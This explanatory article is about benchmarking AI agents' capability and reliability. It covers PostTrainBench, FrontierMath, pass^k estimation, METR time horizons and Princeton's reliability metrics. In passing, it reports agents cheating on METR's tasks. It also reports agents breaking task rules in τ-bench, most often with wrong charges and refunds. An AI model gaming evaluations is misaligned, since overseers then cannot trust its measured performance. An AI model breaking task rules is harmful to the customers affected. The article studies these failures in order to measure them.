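*PostTrainBench* tests whether agents can do part of an AI developer's job, post-training, which turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. An agent gets a small raw model, one H100 graphics processor and ten hours to improve the model's score on a particular benchmark, using any method. According to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench*, the final result averages over four raw models and seven benchmarks. The best agent in the paper reached 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' developers had trained. Agents did better with a narrow goal. For example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought one Gemma model to 89% on a test of using software functions, compared with 67% for the official version.

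Epoch AI points out that agents could score above 51.1%. But the score is an average of percentages, so it cannot exceed 100%, and a small model will probably stop improving well before that. Running the benchmark is also fairly expensive. Maxim AI's *PostTrainBench* reports that an evaluation run costs from less than $35 to about $910, depending on the model, plus roughly $30 of processor time for each pairing of a raw model and a benchmark, or about $840 for 28 pairings.

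Some people read PostTrainBench as a measure of progress towards AI that improves itself, but shash42 objects that its most promising strategy is unavailable to a developer that already has the strongest model. The strategy is to download worked solutions written by a stronger model and train the small model to imitate them. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2, the two leading agents when he wrote, did this in most of their runs.

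Optimisation scores are a poor measure of reliability. Suppose the shop uses an agent to plan its deliveries. On nine days the agent's routes are 10% shorter than the old ones, and on the tenth they are 50% longer. The average saving is still 4%, even though many deliveries are late on the tenth day. The ALE-Bench format also gives agents repeated feedback and chances to correct themselves, which a user who needs a good plan at the first attempt can't offer. To measure reliability, a benchmark builder has to set a threshold, such as beating the existing method, and report the share of runs that meet it.

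### Unsolved problems with checkable solutions

A benchmark can also use problems that nobody has solved, provided a computer can check the solutions. One problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems was to construct a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows and 668 columns, in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. A program can check a proposed grid in moments, but there are far too many possible grids to try them all.

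Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a benchmark of math problems that have resisted serious attempts to solve them. Mathematicians propose the problems, an editorial board judges their importance, and each problem gets its own checking program, or verifier. Models attempt every problem four times, writing up to a million tokens per attempt. The main cost is paying mathematicians to write the problems and verifiers. Epoch AI publishes no percentage scores and retires each problem once somebody solves it. It estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept, for instance because the requested object doesn't exist, so a model's failure on a problem may not reflect its ability.

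The benchmark reached 50 problems in July 2026, but the set keeps changing, according to the log on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page. Epoch AI removed two problems that month because their verifiers might have missed correct solutions. It also removed the first problem that AI had solved, a conjecture about hypergraphs, after deciding it had not been important enough. In August it provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which a researcher from Anthropic had attributed to three people and the company's model Claude. By September people and AI had produced several solutions together, and Epoch AI added a separate label for them. A count of solved problems therefore depends partly on judgements about who did the work.

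FrontierMath Erdős avoids some of these difficulties. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A disproof also counts, so a false conjecture is still a solvable task. The drawback is that models have to translate their arguments into Lean. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines.

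Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because the attempt cost $405 at the model's actual prices. A difference of two successes to none is weak evidence that one model is better than another. If two equally good models solved two problems between them, the same model would solve both about half the time.

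Adamczewski and Bloom learned more by giving Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets:

| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |

Astra solved two conjectures on every attempt and three others only sometimes. This is useful evidence about reliability, but it doesn't come from the benchmark's single-attempt score, and the conditions varied too much for a controlled measurement. The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run.

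Even two equal scores can hide this kind of variation. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs but eight different problems in total, so it solved only four both times. For Open Problems, one accepted solution retires a problem, so nobody then measures how reliably a model can solve it.

Unsolved problems also run out as people and AI systems solve them. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 Erdős conjectures had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 mathematical papers that month. Future models may have seen the 17 solutions in training, which would leave at most 51 conjectures for a fair comparison.

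A fixed list with a fixed budget is still far more informative than an announcement of successes. OpenAI gave its agents about 4,000 open problems and reported solving at least 372, or about 9%. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the company did not say which problems the agents failed to solve. The article also describes an open letter in which 28 Fields Medal winners warned that using open problems to test models could close off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 mathematicians have since signed it.

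### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Builders can also make a benchmark hard by running current models on draft questions and discarding the ones they answer correctly. Humanity's Last Exam accepted a question only if the leading models of the time failed it, according to AfterQuery, a company that sells data to AI developers. The filter raises the difficulty and removes facts that those models already know.

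It also produces a misleadingly low starting score. Suppose the shop runs agent A, which succeeds on 80% of its attempts at any request, and keeps only the 20 requests it failed. Agent A starts at 0% on the new benchmark, but on a second run it will complete about 16 of the 20, because its failures were bad luck. Agent B, which always fails the same requests, would score zero again. shash42 gives a similar example and warns that even a little randomness can make scores grow faster than ability.

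The filter is unfair to the models the builder used for it. If the shop removed all of A's successes, an equally good agent that makes its mistakes on different requests would score about 80% on the remaining set. The leaderboard would then show a large difference between two equal agents. Real models often fail on the same questions, so the distortion is usually smaller.

Wrong answer keys cause more trouble, because they mark a good model's correct answers as failures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the shop drafts 1,000 requests and records the wrong result for 20 of them. An agent that is right 90% of the time fails 98 of the 980 sound requests and nearly all of the 20 bad ones. If the shop keeps only the failures, the share of bad requests rises from 2% to 17%. With an agent that is right 98% of the time, it rises to about half. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, stopped using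 the question-answering benchmark Natural Questions for a similar reason: when GPT-4 got a question wrong, the mistake was more likely to be in the key than in the model's answer.

Filtering also changes what the score measures. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman, 2021) describes the goal as measuring how well a model does a specific task in a specific domain. Questions selected because one model failed them are not a fair sample of any domain. Builders who still want to filter can reduce this bias by running several developers' models several times each and discarding only the questions that all of them reliably pass. Experts should then check the answers to the remaining questions, and comparing the filtered set with an unfiltered sample will show how much the two differ.

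### The case for easy tasks

Systems that solve research problems still make simple mistakes. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly got one of the school problems in GSM8K wrong, and that some models advised walking to a nearby car wash to get a car cleaned. Epoch AI thinks such errors have limited practical importance and expects that a model would probably notice and correct them in a longer task. These errors are also becoming harder to find, and models have come close to the average human score on SimpleBench, a collection of similar questions.

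That is a reasonable argument for work that an agent can revise, such as a computer program. It is weaker for refunds, which are hard to take back. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 requests a day and staff take the hardest 100. If the agent handles the other 900 correctly 99% of the time, it makes nine mistakes a day, all on easier requests. A benchmark built from the hardest 100 would not include any requests of that kind.

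A reliability benchmark may therefore need tasks that systems nearly always complete. These tasks can distinguish between agents that attempt each one often enough, although the usual advice on launch scores would reject them as useless because the average starts close to 100%. With ten attempts at each of 100 easy requests, an agent that is right 99% of the time will fail about ten of the 1,000 attempts, and one that is right 99.9% of the time will fail about one. The shop could use the easy requests to decide which agent may issue refunds without a person checking, and keep a small set of gift-card disputes and other hard cases to see what new agents can do.

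## Scoring repeated success instead of the best attempt

Once the shop has run an agent several times on each of its 100 requests, it can turn the results into more than one score. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. A benchmark reports the average of either one over its tasks. At k = 1 both equal the ordinary success rate. If every attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then for that task:

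pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Agent A, which succeeds on 80% of its attempts at every request, and agent B, which always completes the same 80 requests, move apart quickly as k grows:

| k | Agent A, pass@k | Agent A, pass^k | Agent B, both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 64% | 80% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 41.0% | 80% |
| 8 | 99.9997% | 16.8% | 80% |

If all the requests are equally hard, an agent needs to succeed on about 98.7% of its attempts to reach a pass^8 of 90%, because 0.987^8 is about 0.90. An agent whose failures all fall on the same few requests can reach 90% with a lower average. For example, an agent that always completes 90 of 100 requests and always fails the other 10 has an average success rate of 90% and a pass^8 of 90%.

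### Estimating the scores from a few runs

Nobody knows p for a real agent. The shop only knows that the agent attempted a request n times and succeeded c times. To estimate pass^k, imagine picking k of the n runs at random and asking whether they all succeeded. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k runs from n, where C(n, k) = n! / (k!(n − k)!), and C(c, k) of those groups contain only successes. The share of groups without a failure is the estimate. For pass@k, we count the groups that contain only failures, C(n − c, k), and subtract their share from 1:

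pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose an agent succeeds in three of four runs and k is 2. Three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimated pass^2 is 50%. No pair contains two failures, so the estimated pass@2 is 100%.

The formula for pass^k can give a much lower estimate than raising the observed success rate to the power k. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs of one request, its estimated pass^8 is 2.2%, although 0.8 to the eighth power is 16.8%. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten runs, and only one of them leaves out both failures, so the estimate is 1/45.

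The estimate is still right on average. If agent A's true success rate on a request is 80%, ten runs can turn out like this:

| Successes in 10 runs | How often this happens | Estimated pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% |

The average of the estimates, weighted by how often each occurs, is 16.8%, the true value. The more obvious method, raising the observed success rate to the eighth power, would average 28.7%. That is too high because a lucky 9 or 10 out of 10 raises the result more than an unlucky 6 or 7 lowers it.

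Ten runs therefore give a very imprecise estimate of pass^8 for any single request. Averaging over 100 requests cancels most of the error, so the benchmark's overall score would typically be within about three percentage points of the true value. The shop could publish the average, but it shouldn't declare a particular request safe or unsafe based on that request's estimate of 2.2% or 20%. Estimating pass^k from fewer than k runs requires an assumption about how the successes are distributed.

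Some evaluations report pass^k without enough runs to estimate it reliably. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) built a system at PayPal that simulates customers with different personalities and scores agents by pass^k. Their customer-support experiment combined five tasks with four personalities but ran only 19 simulations, fewer than one per combination. They report pass rates of 50% and 100% for different personalities on the same task, but with so few conversations, one failure could account for that gap.

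### What repeated runs have found

pass@k was already common for code-writing models, where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that worked. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k for customer service, where an agent has to be dependable. Their benchmark works much like the shop's, except that the grader also checks whether the agent has given the simulated customer any information the task requires. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 about airline bookings.

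GPT-4o, the best model they tested, completed 61.2% of the retail tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have completed some of them nearly every time. The researchers also inspected 40 failures and traced 4 of them to errors or ambiguities in the customer's instructions rather than to the agent. They then fixed those instructions.

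The simulated customer also worded the same request differently in each run, so the drop from 61% to 25% reflects the agent's sensitivity to wording as well as randomness in its own output.

More recent agents are better, but they still solve many more tasks at least once than they solve every time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) uses OSWorld, a benchmark of 361 tasks on an ordinary desktop computer, such as changing a setting or adding a row to a spreadsheet. The paper groups tasks by how consistently an agent solves them. Agent S3, a scaffold running GPT-5, solved about 36% of the tasks in all ten runs, 42% in some runs and 22% in none, so it solved about 78% at least once.

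These groups are more useful to a developer than either percentage. For the "sometimes" tasks, the developer can work on making the agent repeat what it has already done successfully. The "never" tasks may need a skill the agent lacks, or they may be broken. However, the boundaries between the groups depend on the number of runs. A task with a 95% success rate has a 60% chance of being classed as "always" after ten runs.

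Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues looked for causes by running agents three times on each task under different conditions. Removing the randomness from token selection can leave an agent making the same mistake every time, and it did not reliably help. With temperature 0 and software whose output doesn't depend on server load, pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for the model OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model.

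Ambiguous instructions mattered more. For the task "Make Times New Roman the default Font", GPT-5 changed the default in the open document, while the grader checked for a change to the program's settings for all documents. Both readings are reasonable. The researchers had a language model rewrite the instructions to mention what the grader would check, then corrected 25 of the rewrites by hand. In separate tests, they kept the original wording and let the agent retry up to five times after a failure, telling it either only that it had failed or also what was wrong.

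| | Average success, original tasks | pass^3, original tasks | pass^3, clearer instructions | pass^3, told only of failure | pass^3, failure explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

Some of the improvement from clearer instructions probably comes from extra help. One task originally asked the agent to add the AI researcher Yann LeCun to a table of scholars. The rewritten version supplied the web address of his profile, so the agent could skip a search that had often gone wrong, and the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. Still, a benchmark builder who sees a low pass^k should read the instructions before blaming the agent.

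### Time horizons at different success rates

Time horizons address the same concern by measuring the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% version, which was developed at METR. METR pays professionals to do software tasks, records how long they take, and runs each agent on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human working time, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80% (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

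These are average success rates, so they don't show whether an agent fails the same tasks each time. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

A model's time horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. In December 2025, METR used its older set of tasks to estimate Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%.

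The philosopher Toby Ord had suggested a simple model of how success should fall with length. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its success rate then halves over each fixed stretch of time, like the amount of a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon h is its half-life:

chance of success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t / h)

If a model fails at a constant rate, completing a task twice as long is like completing two shorter ones in a row, which makes this another form of pass^k. The 80% horizon should then be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. METR's figure is less than a third of that. The gap is smaller for GPT-5. A constant failure rate would predict an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) cites METR's figure of 25 minutes.

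METR's curve doesn't assume a constant failure rate. It is a logistic curve fitted to the logarithm of human time, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, which means that each doubling of a task's length reduces the odds of success by the same proportion. The two published values for Opus 4.5 imply a reduction of about a third per doubling. Extending both curves shows how much they disagree (METR publishes only the 50% and 80% values):

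| Success rate | Opus 4.5, METR's curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 27 min | 93 min |
| 90% | about 7 min | 44 min |
| 99% | about 7 seconds | about 4 min |

The fitted curve is shallower largely because human working time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for an AI system. The agent fails some half-hour tasks every time and easily completes some five-hour tasks. Ord's model could be correct for each task and still fail for the whole set. If half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours, the overall 50% horizon is about 2 hours 36 minutes, and the 80% horizon is 38 minutes instead of the 50 minutes that a single constant rate would predict.

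The 27-minute figure also falls where the curve is least trustworthy. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, although difficulty rises steadily with length elsewhere. In that range, a small change in measured success can move the 80% horizon by many minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes also takes much less progress than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

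METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. It expects horizons at high success rates to grow at a similar pace, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. That is a reasonable guess about growth, but someone deploying an agent needs to know how long the horizon is, which is still unknown.

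The 50% horizons of newer models are longer and much less certain. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could move an estimate from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR (2026) had already acknowledged that its enlarged set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Estimates also depend on whether METR counts runs in which the agent cheated.

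The human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in them would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation he tried, so the trend is more reliable than any model's exact horizon.

In November 2026, METR updated its time horizon chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

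Agents do worse on everyday research work than on METR's tidy software tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Their success rate also varied widely by type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

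In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in practice. He notes that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict. This is good evidence against applying METR's horizons to a company's daily work. It doesn't show that METR's measurements on its own tasks are wrong, and METR also reports that agents do worse on messier tasks.

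### Objections to pass^k

Pass^k allows for correction within an attempt. An agent that issues the wrong refund but reverses it before the conversation ends has succeeded, because the grader looks only at the final state. This addresses critics who can object that repeated-success scores ignore the chance to correct mistakes in real work, where a programmer reruns a failed test and a clerk notices a wrong total before sending it. Agents correct mistakes too, and Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the growth in time horizons to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

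Retrying after a failed attempt is different, because someone has to discover the failure. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues told GPT-5 only that it had failed, its pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 55.7%. That information came from the grader, which had the answer key. A shop's live system has no answer key, and a customer who receives too much money may not complain. Yao and colleagues excluded methods that learn from a failed attempt because a customer-service agent gets only one chance to serve the customer.

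Where a check exists, the builder can include it in the system under test. Suppose a staff member notices every failure by agent A and has it try once more. The combined system succeeds 96% of the time, raising its pass^8 from 16.8% to 72%. If the check misses some failures, the benchmark should include those misses too.

The choice of k is also somewhat arbitrary, and it can decide which agent wins. An invented agent C that succeeds on 85% of its attempts at every request beats agent B at k = 1, but at k = 2 its score drops to 72% and B wins. A supplier could pick whichever value makes its product look best. A builder can prevent this by fixing k before the runs begin and publishing the number of successes on every task, so that readers can calculate the score for any k up to the number of runs.

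pass^k also mixes ability with consistency. An agent that fails every task every time scores zero, although it is perfectly consistent, and only a separate measure of outcome consistency would show that.

Repeated runs also cost money. In τ-bench, one retail conversation cost $0.38 for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated customer, so running all 115 tasks once would cost about $70, and eight times about $560. Yao and colleagues give about $200 for a single run, which is nearly three times what their own prices imply. Most companies can afford $560. For FrontierMath Erdős, where one attempt may cost $300, eight attempts at each of the 68 conjectures could cost $163,200. The repeated runs also make the average score more precise, so they are useful for more than pass^k. But a builder with a fixed budget may learn more from adding new tasks than from running the old ones an eighth time.

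### Choosing k from the intended use

For pass^k, a sensible k is the number of times the same task will come up before anyone would notice and correct a mistake. A company that wants an agent to prepare the same report every month, and audits the reports once a year, might choose 12. If a shop's staff review refunds every Friday and get about eight requests a week about goods that arrived cracked, pass^8 on such a request estimates the agent's chance of handling all of that week's requests correctly.

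Pass^8 measures how reliably an agent handles the same request eight times, not its chance of handling eight different customers correctly. Agents A and B each have an 80% chance of success on every new request, so if eight requests arrive at random from the shop's whole mail, each agent has a 16.8% chance of getting all eight right, even though B's pass^8 is 80%. The average success rate is the right figure for estimating the number of mistakes in a day's mail.

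For pass@k, k should be the number of attempts someone can make and check. A programmer whose tests reliably catch bad code might set k to the number of attempts the budget covers. In a test of dangerous capabilities, k could be the number of attempts an attacker can make before the defender shuts off access. If a user will make one attempt at a task that won't come up again, k is 1 and only the average needs to be reported, though a few repeats will still show whether the failures are predictable.

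Sometimes the use calls for a k far larger than the number of runs the shop can afford. If a common request arrives 1,000 times between reviews, the shop can't run it 1,000 times for every agent, and it can't safely extrapolate from ten runs. Agents with success rates of 99.9% and 99.99% would both usually pass all ten, but their chances of completing 1,000 attempts without a failure are 37% and 90%. The shop could instead report pass^8 and have staff review that type of request after every eight cases until it has enough live results to justify a longer gap.

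## Scoring robustness, confidence and the cost of errors

pass^k measures whether an agent can repeat a success when nothing about the request changes. In a real shop, customers word the same complaint differently, databases time out, and some mistakes cost far more than others. Rabanser and colleagues, a team at Princeton University, propose twelve metrics that cover these problems too. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

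| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way on repeated runs? | Outcomes, kinds of action, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Wording, data formats, tool failures |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it is likely to fail? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
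| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm |

### How the metrics work

Outcome consistency depends on p, the share of an agent's attempts at a task that succeeded:

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

A task scores 1 if the agent completes it in all five runs or fails it in all five. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Two more metrics compare the kinds and order of the agent's actions across its successful runs. Resource consistency falls as the agent's costs, running time and number of calls vary more between runs.

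Robustness compares accuracy before and after a change:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / original accuracy, with a maximum of 1

If an agent completes 80 of the shop's 100 requests but only 72 after someone rewords them, its robustness to wording is 0.90.

To measure predictability, the researchers ask the agent after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that it succeeded. Calibration is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. To score it, they group the attempts by confidence, average the gaps between confidence and success rate across the groups, giving more weight to groups with more attempts, and subtract the result from 1. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Princeton's *Methodology* counts ties as half, so an agent whose confidence is unrelated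 to its success scores 0.5.

The Brier score reflects both properties. With c for the stated confidence, as a fraction, and y equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

It is a proper scoring rule, which means that an agent's expected score is highest when it reports its true chance of success. (Most textbooks leave out the "1 −", so that lower is better.) Suppose three refund agents each get 80 of the 100 requests right but report their confidence differently:

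| Stated confidence (invented) | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% every time | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 80% every time | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 95% when right, 30% when wrong | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The agent that always reports 80% is perfectly calibrated, but staff can't tell which 20 decisions to check. The last agent is slightly less well calibrated but far more useful, because staff could catch all 20 mistakes by reviewing every decision with a confidence below 50%.

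Safety combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how much harm this could do:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. If a task has several violations, only the worst counts.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would still have an excellent average, so they treat safety as a hard constraint.

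But their safety score has the same problem because it is also an average. An agent that commits one high-severity violation in 100 tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits four trivial ones. Anyone using the score should also ask for the number of severe violations.

### What improved across 15 models

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which asks an assistant to find answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code, and the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that other researchers had verified. The protocol had six parts:

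- They planned five runs of every task, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it.
- GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations.
- The harness injected tool failures, such as timeouts and server errors, into calls with a probability of 0.2.
- It also changed formats, for example by renaming "flight_number" to "flightNumber" or turning 14:00 into 2:00 PM.
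- The agent rated its confidence after finishing each task.
- GPT-4o read the transcripts and judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

Accuracy rose much more than the overall reliability score. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages the two benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Three of the agents show the pattern on τ-bench, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* pages:

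| τ-bench, 26 airline tasks | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Compliance (share without a violation) | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

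Calibration and compliance improved most. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in nearly two thirds of its attempts, compared with about one in 20 for the two newer models. The remaining violations matter to a shop, because wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind across all the models.

Outcome consistency barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The published percentages fit three runs of each of the 26 τ-bench tasks, 78 attempts in total, rather than the five runs per task that the paper describes. If that is right, GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six tasks and GPT-5.5 on five, so the whole difference comes from one task.

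The contrast is sharper on GAIA. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA shows GPT-5.5 with almost twice the accuracy of GPT-5.2 (62.8% and 33.2%), but their outcome consistency is 0.60 and 0.58. Calibration rose from 0.81 to 0.88, while discrimination fell from 0.80 to 0.76. GPT-5.5's confidence therefore matched its average success rate better, but was slightly worse at showing which answers were wrong. (The study also ran GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, as a separate agent.)

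Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task, so its runs differ more. Across runs, agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. Varying the order makes an agent harder to audit, but it doesn't harm a customer who gets the right refund either way.

### Problems with the metrics

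Outcome consistency rewards consistent failure as much as consistent success. This raised Claude 3 Haiku's score on τ-bench. Assuming three attempts per task, it failed at least 16 of the 26 tasks on all three. On GAIA, it answered 12.9% of questions correctly and had an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as the most accurate agent, which answered 79.2% correctly. The metric is informative only alongside accuracy or pass^k.

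Outcome consistency also depends on the number of runs. Agent A, which succeeds on 80% of its attempts at every request, would score 0.36 with unlimited runs. It would average about 0.49 with five runs and about 0.57 with three, because a short series is more likely to be all successes or all failures. Two agents' scores are comparable only if both had the same number of runs.

The researchers have already corrected this metric once. The original formula used the five runs to estimate the variance of a larger population, which made the result negative for any task with mixed outcomes. The software raised negative results to zero, so an agent that succeeded in four of five runs got the same score on that task as one that succeeded in two. Four readers spotted the mistake in the preprint.

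Robustness to tool failures was close to perfect for most agents, but the test may have been too easy. In the paper's pseudocode, the harness itself retries a failed call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees a failure only if all three retries fail:

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

So only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent, rather than 20%. An agent that makes 20 calls per task would see at least one error in about a third of its tasks. If the real software works like the pseudocode, the high scores partly measure the harness's ability to recover.

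Paraphrases are also difficult to get right. One of the paper's examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The paraphrase asks for the population of Paris, which removes two steps of reasoning. Another example, from a stronger setting that the main results don't use, changes "3 checked bags" to three bags, although an airline may charge for checked bags separately. A builder should have people confirm that each paraphrase asks for the same thing and is just as hard. For the refund benchmark, the shop should discard a paraphrase if someone reading it would choose a different refund from the one in the correct final state of the order database.

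The agents rated their confidence only after finishing, when a refund agent would already have sent the money. A rating at that point can help staff choose which decisions to review, but it can't prevent a mistake. It may also benefit from information the agent didn't have earlier, such as an annoyed reply from the simulated customer. To test whether an agent can tell when to ask for help, the shop would need to record the agent's confidence just before its first irreversible action.

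On τ-bench, the confidence that models reported after attempting a task was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. For most models, excluding the least confident attempts improved accuracy no more than excluding random ones. Rabanser and colleagues tested self-reported confidence because companies that use leading models through standard interfaces can't inspect the models' internal probabilities, which is a reasonable justification.

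The safety scores rely on GPT-4o, an older model than most of those it judged, and the researchers list human validation as future work. GPT-4o's instructions describe a rating of 6 to 8 out of 10 as high severity and give exposed personal data as an example, but the scoring formula counts ratings above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, so a privacy breach rated 7 gets half the maximum weight. A shop can avoid some of these problems by using a program to check certain rules, such as whether a refund exceeds the price the customer paid.

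The overall score has risen slowly partly because of how it is scaled. An agent that completes only a sixth of its tasks already gets 0.69, which leaves little room for improvement. Robustness makes up a third of the total, and all 15 agents scored between 0.84 and 0.99 on it. Outcome consistency, arguably the most important metric for a customer, makes up only a ninth. The claim that reliability has barely improved is fair for outcome consistency but too strong for calibration or compliance.

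### Does reliability follow from capability?

Models may become robust as they master a task, in which case robustness may not need to be measured separately. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested several models on a range of datasets, varying factors such as wording and temperature. They found a strong positive correlation between performance and robustness, which they define as consistency across inputs with the same meaning. Robustness depended mainly on competence at the particular task rather than on general properties of the model. They conclude that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness and that companies can already deploy models on the older tasks those models have mastered.

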